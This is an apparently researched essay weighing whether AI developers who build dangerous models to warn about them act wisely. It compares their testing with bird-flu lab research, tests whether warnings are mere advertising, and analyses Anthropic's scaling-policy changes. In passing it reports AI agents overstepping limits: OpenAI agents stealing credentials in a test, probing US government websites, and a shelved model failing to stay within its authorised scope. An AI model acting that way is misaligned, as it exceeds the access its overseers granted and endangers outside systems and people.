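Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate this risk at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, so the total grows with the number of laboratories. By 2017, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At those rates, their combined risk would be 0.14% to 1.4% a year.

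Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, replied that the assumptions behind such estimates needed rigorous scrutiny. In his own laboratory, he wrote, trained staff handle animals in pairs, do every experiment in closed cabinets, wear protective equipment and are vaccinated against H5N1. An average across many laboratories could well overstate the danger in a laboratory with these precautions. The American record also looks reassuring. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* counts 11 laboratory infections with dangerous organisms between 2004 and 2010, none of which killed anybody or spread to anyone else.

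In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) accepted that none of the reported American infections in those years was viral. But they pointed to accidental infections at high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Russia and Taiwan, and argued that many infections go unreported. They also explained that if nobody has become infected in N laboratory-years, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3/N. Even 1,000 laboratory-years without an infection would be compatible with a rate of 0.3%, higher than the one they had used.

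In 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, describe how the pause allowed time for an official review, new policy guidance, and an independent study of risks and benefits, which their firm, Gryphon Scientific, carried out. Gryphon estimated the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, and judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk. The accident estimate is well below what Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates imply for more than a few laboratories, but it is not negligible. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky projects individually before funding them.

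AI developers have nothing as thorough as the Gryphon study. The closest is Anthropic's count of six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Even a rate that low will produce accidents when developers run hundreds of thousands of tests. They also cannot safely estimate the total by multiplying this rate by the number of runs, as virologists do with laboratory-years, because agents can help one another, and hundreds of runs at OpenAI went wrong together.

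The virologists' critics also proposed an ethical test that applies to AI. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) draws on the Nuremberg Code, a set of principles for medical research written after the Second World War. It argues that an experiment that endangers people is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh the risk and could not be achieved by safer means. OpenAI's July test does badly by this standard, because tighter isolation and the monitoring that OpenAI already had would have made it safer while still measuring how well the models could hack. Some information might have been lost, since Anthropic notes that internet access can make a test more realistic.

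The comparison is weaker in other respects. An escaped virus copies itself and nobody can switch it off, whereas OpenAI could shut down its agents and revoke the credentials they had stolen. Frontier models are also commercial products. Cancelling the bird flu experiments would have removed the danger they created, because nobody sells a virus that spreads between ferrets. If OpenAI had cancelled its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, customers would still have had the model, and OpenAI would have known less about what it could do. The unreleased research model was more like the virus, since OpenAI built it for research, not for sale.

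AI development is also harder to stop because it is commercial. The US government could halt much of the American flu research by withholding grants. AI developers are funded by sales and private investment, so a government would have to restrict their work by law to get the same result.

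## When a warning is taken for advertising

Sales and private investment fund frontier AI, so a developer that warns the public about its models is also speaking to customers and investors. If it says a model can break into major operating systems, an investor can conclude that the model is very good at programming. If it also asks for strict rules, competitors may suspect it wants rules they can't afford to follow. The danger may still be real, but people who suspect a sales pitch will discount the warning.

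### How much a seller's warning is worth

A warning is good evidence of danger only if the developer would have been much less likely to give it without the danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. She expects a developer to issue a warning 90% of the time if its model is dangerous, and 60% of the time if it is harmless, because warnings attract attention. When she hears a warning, she should raise her estimate to

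(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

Now suppose that nothing bad happens, and she decides that this developer would warn about 85% of its harmless models. Its next warning raises her estimate from 50% to only 51%, even if the model is dangerous.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with paragraphs of coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), along with the training code and dataset, but published a technical paper and a smaller version that MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size.

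OpenAI made fairly cautious claims. It called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the decision would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It admitted that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics it produced reasonable text only about half the time. But OpenAI reported that GPT-2 had set records on several language tests, and it ended the announcement by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped to found Anthropic, were among the announcement's seven authors.

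Some readers took the caution for publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed accusations that the company wanted to generate hype, though the former intern had been shocked by how good GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns was. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but warned of the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Because the case for releasing the model had received little careful thought, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set one out.

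The online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that developers had to consider misuse. The opposing essay, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, described a flurry of news stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that did not appear in OpenAI's announcement.

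Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger versions in stages and shared the full model with outside researchers:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters released | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | People could use such models for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told it that they had reproduced GPT-2 |
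| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

The outside researchers found that the model could do much of what OpenAI had feared. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell experiment in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the best of GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone.

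When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported that readers had given the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version that was already public. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little danger. OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found nobody doing it.

OpenAI's finding does not prove that the warning was a false alarm. Until that day the public had only had the smaller versions, so the finding could not show what people would do with the full model. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know about every threat. And if misuse was rare partly because OpenAI had held the model back, the precaution helped make the warning look mistaken, which is a problem for anyone who warns of a danger and then helps prevent it.

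The episode also leaves open whether OpenAI was sincere. Withholding GPT-2 cost OpenAI no sales, because it would otherwise have given the model away. The decision influenced other developers. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also held back their largest models, but Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times as large.

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, critics recalled OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, on techtrenches.dev, compares the two cases and points out that Clark, who publicly argued for withholding GPT-2, later co-founded Anthropic. The two companies did announce their models in similar ways, but their evidence was very different. OpenAI was predicting what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic had found flaws in software that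 people were already using, and the software's maintainers could check those flaws.

### The charges of 2026

In June, an article in The Next Web set Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings beside their new models and share filings. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 a day before Amodei called for binding regulation. OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares on 8 June, the same day its leaders proposed an international body with the power to slow frontier AI. Both companies were also offering customers free or extra use of their coding tools. The article's less charitable reading is that "publishing safety research and calling for international coordination costs nothing", whereas new models and share offerings are real commitments.

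In October 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He was answering a post in which Clark had called AI a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. By August 2026 he was warning against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead.

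Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He noted that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue or training costs below a set level, or apply only to the most advanced models, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn adds that San Francisco regulates food safety and still has more than 3,000 restaurants, though he accepts that large chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

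Exemptions of this kind answer the complaint about start-ups better than they answer the broader charge of regulatory capture. A company with ten employees would be exempt, but a company about to reach the frontier would not, and that is the kind of competitor the leading companies have most reason to fear. Whether a particular bill would entrench Anthropic depends on the bill's thresholds and the cost of compliance, not on whether Sacks is right about Anthropic's motive.

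In September Amodei called for a slower pace of development and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Sacks told them to go ahead. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), a conservative commentary, reprints at length a post in which he argued that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that slowing down would earn them goodwill for a later discussion of regulation, and that if they didn't, he would take it as proof that they had wanted regulatory capture all along or that the campaign was an election-season trick. He was blunter in later remarks on CBS News, saying "If you can't control it, then don't do it", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside’*.

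That September, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, accused Anthropic of "unfalsifiable circular logic" for pursuing a technology that it says could kill many people, on the grounds that going more slowly would be more dangerous. If AI is fairly safe, Anthropic has no reason to stop, and if AI is very dangerous, Anthropic says it is all the more important for a careful company to lead. The columnist concludes that under this logic nothing could make the company stop.

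Anthropic's stated position is somewhat more flexible than that. Its 2023 plan included a case in which it would try to get everyone to stop, and in November 2026 it disclosed that it had delayed training its next model. But Amodei still ruled out a halt, so it is fair to ask what finding would change his mind.

Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, says that the company largely provoked the recent race to build self-improving AI because its leaders thought such a race would happen anyway. He adds that OpenAI had to drop projects such as its video generator, Sora, to keep up. Business Insider reported his answers, and 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026) relayed them in Chinese. Coxon is making a claim about cause and effect rather than pointing out a fault in logic, and he had worked at both companies. But he is one witness, and OpenAI could have had other reasons to cut Sora.

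### Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

Coxon had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to him, executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, companies understate their fears in public rather than exaggerate them to sell products.

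Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its safety methods, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but described the risk from present models as low. Coxon drew the same distinction on CNN. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports him saying that there was currently "no risk of extinction" and that the worst today's models could do was hack into things and damage infrastructure.

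That distinction makes the advertising explanation less convincing in Hubinger's case. Someone using fear to promote his company's products would exaggerate what they can do now. Hubinger played down the present models and admitted that his employer had no solution for later ones. Still, his estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check, and he works for a company whose value depends on people expecting AI to become very powerful.

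Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that he presented the resignation as a complaint about the whole industry and said that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company in it. Coxon's own post said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Both statements can be true, since the most responsible of several reckless companies may still be reckless, but Amodei chose the one that flattered his company. He also repeated that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would control the technology.

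In testimony published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false", because researchers had worried about extinction for decades before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. The companies therefore did not invent the fear, but they could still be using it for publicity, and Krueger allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

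Krueger thinks the executives are desperate. He says they expect to build something that frightens them within a few years and would like somebody to stop the race, but wrongly believe nobody can. He proposes restricting the huge stocks of chips and the energy that training requires. He also mentions less sympathetic motives, including money and, for some people in the industry, a wish to see AI replace humanity. In his view, a developer can be entirely sincere about the danger and still make it worse, because it has given up too early on stopping.

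### Words and acts that cost money

Outsiders can't read an executive's mind, but they can look at what he gives up. CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 paper from the Georgetown research centre, examines how governments and companies can use *costly signals* to show what they intend to do about AI. A costly signal is an act that is believable because someone who did not mean it would find it too expensive. CSET distinguishes four kinds by when the sender pays:

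| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public promise | Promising publicly to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Checking AI systems continuously |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering the money | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

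Costly signals work by making false warnings rarer. The official who thought developers would warn about 60% of harmless models had good reason to be sceptical. If warning cost developers so much money that they would do it for only 10% of harmless models, the same calculation would raise her estimate of the danger from 50% to 90%.

An essay about the dangers of AI costs its author very little, unless it contains a promise that people can hold him to. Holding back a model costs more, as Anthropic did with Claude in 2022. OpenAI took three expensive steps in the late summer and autumn of 2026:

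- In August it disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Some of its largest training runs were still on hold. According to Kahn, it also acted because its unreleased Astra model posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules.
- In September it paused training of its latest models again, after its agents had probed US government websites, as the Associated Press reported.
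- Later that month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, explained that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the strongest evidence of the three, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and gave up the sales. But a company that cared only about money might have done the same. Sacks had made this argument about slowing down in general before OpenAI shelved the model. He said that AI companies face enormous liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack and that customers prefer models that behave predictably, so after the Hugging Face attack it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that it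 was worried about its present models, but weak evidence of what it believes about superintelligence.

Sacks's argument also makes his own test hard to pass, because he told the companies to prove their sincerity by slowing down and, in the same post, gave them a selfish reason to do so. A company would send a more convincing signal by holding back a model that customers wanted and that worked as they expected. Anthropic came closer to this when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale, since the model's hacking ability endangered outsiders and wasn't a defect for buyers. But it gave up general sales of a model of that class for only about two months.

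The six-week delay to training that Anthropic disclosed in November could be expensive. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Kahn. If a delay had pushed that growth back by six weeks, about half of the period, Anthropic's annualised revenue in August would have been about $9 billion lower. This is an upper limit, because a company can keep selling its existing models during a delay. Outsiders also depend on the company to tell them that it has paused and why, and a signal they can't verify is less useful to them.

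An act that looks costly may also earn a company enough to cover the cost. Kim, a blogger, cites a *Guardian* report that Claude became the top free app in Apple's American store after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. If customers reward a company for taking a stand, other companies have a commercial reason to do the same, and people can infer less from the stand about what the company believes.

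Coxon's resignation is harder to explain by self-interest. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, agrees that an organised network helped publicise it, but thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. Goertzel also says Coxon was worried about AI long before he worked on it. This supports Coxon's sincerity but weakens the story that what he saw inside the companies frightened him. Willingness to lose money shows that someone believes a warning, but they can still be wrong.

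### Do investors and the public respond as critics claim?

If warnings work as advertising, they should make investors or customers more eager. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in May, less than two months after it announced Mythos Preview, and by August its annualised revenue was more than seven times what it had been at the end of 2025. These figures show that warnings did not frighten investors away, but they don't show that warnings attracted anyone. Kahn, summarising Bloomberg's report, credits strong demand for Anthropic's coding tools, and investors would have noticed those sales without any warning.

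Some of the industry's own investors think warnings are bad for business. Gavin Baker complained in August that Amodei had helped turn Americans against AI and data centres, and asked him to be a more positive advocate for his industry, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*. Baker's complaint fits badly with the idea that fear sells AI, but it is compatible with Sacks's charge, since warnings could hurt the industry as a whole while helping Anthropic obtain favourable rules. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause of the backlash. He blamed a general distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, and said AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised, but neither he nor Baker offered a measurement of how much warnings had contributed.

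The evidence that suspicion makes people ignore warnings is also thin. Sacks is an influential example, and he has dismissed a staged test, a call for regulation and a resignation in much the same terms. But he also opposes a regulator because he fears losing to China, so he might reject the same proposals from someone with nothing to sell. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, so a warning from inside the industry can still get attention, though views don't measure whether readers believed it.

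Researchers could test these claims fairly cheaply. They could show the same warning to randomly chosen groups of people, attributing it to a company for one group, a former employee for another and a university scientist for a third. They could then ask each group how dangerous AI is and whether they would buy the company's product or support a law. To study investors, they could examine how Anthropic's share price has moved after its executives' warnings since the company joined the Nasdaq on 19 November, though they would need many warnings to separate their effect from that of other news.

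## Would the technology have been built anyway?

A developer that sincerely fears AI, and whose warning everybody believes, may still have made a mistake by building a system that nobody else would have built for another decade. It added much less danger if a competitor was about to finish the same system. The defence of building AI to warn about it depends most on the premise that someone else would soon have built it anyway.

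### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic uses the premise to justify its own existence. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, it acknowledges that its position is peculiar because it is developing what it thinks might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to those who care less about safety.

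Amodei was less tentative in January 2026, when he called humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". The critic Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's essay essentially affirms a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless.

"Coming regardless" could mean that somebody would build powerful AI eventually, or that somebody would build it within months. Only the second meaning gives a developer much of a defense. If powerful AI would have arrived in 2050 without today's leading companies but arrives in 2030 with them, it was coming anyway, but those companies still deprived the world of 20 years to prepare.

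The bet also depends on a careful developer keeping a careless one out of the lead. But OpenAI stayed in the race after Anthropic's founders left to start their own company, so the number of frontier developers grew. In one of the race models discussed earlier, adding a firm shifts spending from safety to speed. Anthropic's presence can still reduce the danger if it makes the other developers more careful, but that claim needs its own evidence.

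### Would somebody else have done it soon?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, disputed the premise that the technology would have been built anyway. It responded to Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano had argued that RLHF made up a small part of total progress in AI, and that it was increasingly certain that somebody would have used it anyway.

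Conjecture replied that an idea that seemed obvious to insiders could go unused for a long time, because very few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they were under little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text-based game, knew of it a few years before it became widely known. After that, AI companies trained their models to reason this way, and the models became significantly more capable.

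This is good evidence about the early years, but by Conjecture's own reasoning it is less relevant to 2026. Several rich companies now compete for the same abilities, so a useful idea is less likely to go unnoticed. The premise that the technology would be built anyway has become truer, partly because of what the builders did while relying on it, so it defends Mythos Preview better than it defends GPT-3.

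Conjecture also argued that because AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, a small push early on has large effects later. That is true of how capable AI becomes, but not necessarily of when it becomes dangerous. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year and a discovery makes models 10% more capable overnight. The difference in capability keeps growing after that, but every later milestone arrives earlier by the same amount:

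12 months × log₂(1.1) ≈ 1.65 months

The discovery makes each milestone arrive about seven weeks sooner, no matter how early the discovery itself is made. It does more damage if it also raises the rate of progress, for example by attracting investors and engineers. If progress became 10% faster, a milestone five years away would arrive after 60 / 1.1 ≈ 54.5 months, five and a half months early. The excitement around a demonstration could therefore speed up AI more than the technical advance behind it.

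Small accelerations also add up. If ten groups each bring dangerous AI forward by a month, each can truthfully say it made little difference, but together they have brought it forward by ten months. Conjecture adds that any group can push AI forward without asking the others, and that people gain money and prestige by finding reasons to do it. It concludes that the case for doing so must be overwhelming, not merely plausible. The incentives are a good reason for suspicion, but it is hard to judge whether a case is overwhelming without some estimate of the harm and the benefit.

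Christiano also argued that if developers hold a technique back, people underestimate AI for longer, and change comes more abruptly when they find out they were wrong. This resembles the case for demonstrations. Conjecture answered that nobody can draw out a model's hidden abilities without discovering new ones, and that no good theory predicts which will be safe. This is a reason to be careful even when testing existing models.

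### The founders and GPT-3

Some critics argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had acted as moderate accelerators, repeatedly choosing courses that sped up AI while giving safety as their reason. Anthropic confirmed some of the main facts in 2023, when it wrote that in 2019 several of its founders had worked out *scaling laws*, which describe how predictably a model improves as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. The critics add that the team published its results where competitors could read them, and that some of its members helped develop RLHF, which made such models easier to sell.

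The critics argue that without OpenAI, which did the most to remove the obstacles, a product like ChatGPT would have come at least a few years later. They point out that Google invented the transformer, the design these models rely on, but its executives were unwilling to invest much more in language models even after GPT-3. They also suggest that if OpenAI had scaled up more slowly, Microsoft might not have made the investment that paid for GPT-3's computing power.

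The evidence from GPT-3's imitators suggests a smaller effect. Cottier estimated that knowing about GPT-3 saved DeepMind and Google six months, and probably no more than 18. But he measured the effect of one model on two laboratories, and the critics are talking about the effect of several years of work. DeepMind's early start is also weaker evidence that the technology was inevitable than it seems. DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, eight months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, so it may have been following OpenAI already. However, the critics offer "a few years" as a guess and do not show how they reached it.

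Some defenders accept that the founders sped up AI but think this matters less than who builds it. They argue that if everyone who worries about AI refuses to work on it, only people who don't worry will build it, and the delay will be too short to make up for that. Whether they are right depends on how much safer the worried researchers make the systems they build and how much good the delay would do.

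Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, has said that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start if he had declined. He spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety. But he called criticism of his investment fair if he thinks of his choice as a policy that others who reason like him will also follow. He acknowledged that investors known for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit. He also said he could not be sure whether the work he supported did more good than harm, and that a world in which he had refused to invest did not look obviously better to him.

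His main argument works well for money, because money from one investor is as useful as money from another. It works less well for Anthropic's founders, who would have been harder to replace than Tallinn because few engineers could train a model of GPT-3's size.

### Claude's releases

Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is the closest thing to a test of the premise that the technology would have been built anyway. Anthropic had trained the model by the spring of 2022. OpenAI set off the rush to release chatbots roughly six to nine months later, when it released ChatGPT at the end of November. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the rush, but it may have delayed it by those months. Nobody can know, because that depends on whether the public would have taken to Claude as it took to ChatGPT.

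In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei took some credit for this, saying Anthropic had not caused the big acceleration after ChatGPT. In an interview on another podcast, he said Anthropic should not race ahead or build up hype, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

Several people understood Anthropic to have promised more. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Another person, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only its second-best model and wait for a competitor to go first. The first two generations of Claude fitted that description, and Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

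But Anthropic predicted, in a pitch to investors that leaked in April 2023, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". In March 2024 it released Claude 3 and presented it as better than its competitors' models. Critics called this a broken promise. Defenders replied that Claude 3 was only slightly better than GPT-4, which was a year old by then, and that a newer version of GPT-4 still beat it on several tests. Some Anthropic employees said that staying behind the frontier had been a general aim and never a commitment.

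Whatever Amodei promised, the change affects how far Anthropic can rely on the premise. If a developer waits for a competitor to release a model and then matches it, the competitor's release shows that the technology was coming anyway, but a developer that goes first has to predict what its competitors would have done. Anthropic went first with Mythos Preview, so its claim that others would soon have the same abilities was a forecast.

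### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy implicitly required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures.

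From the beginning the policy had an exception for competitors, and Anthropic widened it twice. The wording of the first two versions comes from Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI:

| Version | When competitors' behaviour would let Anthropic do less |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent |
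| October 2024 | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | By default. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk |

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic first gave its staff Mythos Preview. Anthropic justified the change by saying that others would go ahead. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI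 safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) he writes that he never saw getting responsible developers to slow down alone as part of the plan, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One critic commented on the post that Anthropic employees had told him this policy, unlike any vague promises about the frontier, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund were also rather negative at first, but came to think that honesty about the company's constraints was better than a promise it would not keep.

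The new rule makes sense for a single company, but it has an odd result if every company adopts it. Suppose two developers both have weak safeguards and both believe the risk is too high. Neither has a significant lead or can point to a careful competitor, so the rule doesn't require either to pause. Each correctly expects the other to go ahead, and its own decision to continue is part of the reason the other does. In that situation, no developer could prevent powerful AI by pausing alone, but all of them together could.

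Anthropic recognises the problem and says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety of every frontier developer. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get stronger regulation than its own reasoning implied it should. It has since asked for binding rules, in June and in November.

Version 3.0 also created a formal procedure for arguing from this premise. Anthropic may justify going ahead on the grounds that its *marginal risk* is low, meaning that its models add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models create anyway. If it relies heavily on that argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a report that sets out what it knows about its competitors, explains the benefits of continuing, and describes what it has done to alert the public and governments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body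 meant to represent the public's interest, must approve the report. This at least requires the company to give reasons for believing that the danger would exist without it. But the company still writes the report itself, and Williams and Freund note that outside review is required only under narrow conditions.

### How often would the warning have to work?

A simple formula shows how much depends on the premise. The net change in risk from building a system as a warning is

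m × r + d − q × f × p

where

- m is the number of months by which the project brings dangerous AI forward;
- r is the risk that each lost month of preparation adds;
- d is the direct hazard of the system itself, from accidents, theft and misuse;
- q is the chance that the warning leads to protection;
- f is the share of the risk that this protection would remove;
- p is the risk of catastrophe to begin with.

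The project reduces risk only if the result is below zero, so the chance of success has to be greater than (m × r + d) / (f × p).

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Let the starting risk be 10%, and let a successful warning remove a fifth of it, or two percentage points. Let each lost month add 0.1 points and the system itself another 0.1. A project that brings dangerous AI forward by three months then adds 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 points, and 0.4 / 2 = 20%, so the warning must have at least a 20% chance of working. Other values of m give:

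| Months brought forward | Risk added (percentage points) | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 35% |
| 12 | 1.3 | 65% |
| 19 | 2.0 | 100% |

If a project sped up AI development by more than 19 months, it would not be worthwhile even if its warning were certain to work. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 saved DeepMind and Google between one and 18 months. If a similar project saved everybody that much time, its warning would need a chance of working of between 10% and 95% for the project to break even. The best available estimate of a speed-up is therefore too imprecise to show whether such a project would be worthwhile.

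The answer depends just as much on the other numbers. If the warning would remove only a twentieth of the risk, a three-month speed-up needs an 80% chance of success, and no chance of success is high enough to justify a 12-month speed-up. If extra months do nothing for safety, r is zero, and a 5% chance is enough for a speed-up of any length. Many arguments that seem to be about whether AI was inevitable are partly about r, because people who expect little benefit from a delay have less reason to care who sped up development.

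Anthropic has published some evidence on how likely a warning is to work. Its original policy set danger thresholds partly in the hope that crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, safety had won little support in the US federal government, which had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth.

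Karnofsky, who helped design policies of this kind in 2023, now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious danger but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed. Anthropic added safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could not show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

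Mythos Preview removed this ambiguity for hacking. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's risks had become "undeniable" in the last few months. Until then, he explained, safety advocates had mostly asked for measures such as transparency laws and chip export controls, because nothing stronger had seemed possible. But the new evidence did not lead to binding American policy, and the September accord was voluntary. The record suggests that a vivid demonstration has a good chance of getting software repaired but a much lower chance of getting AI developers restrained.

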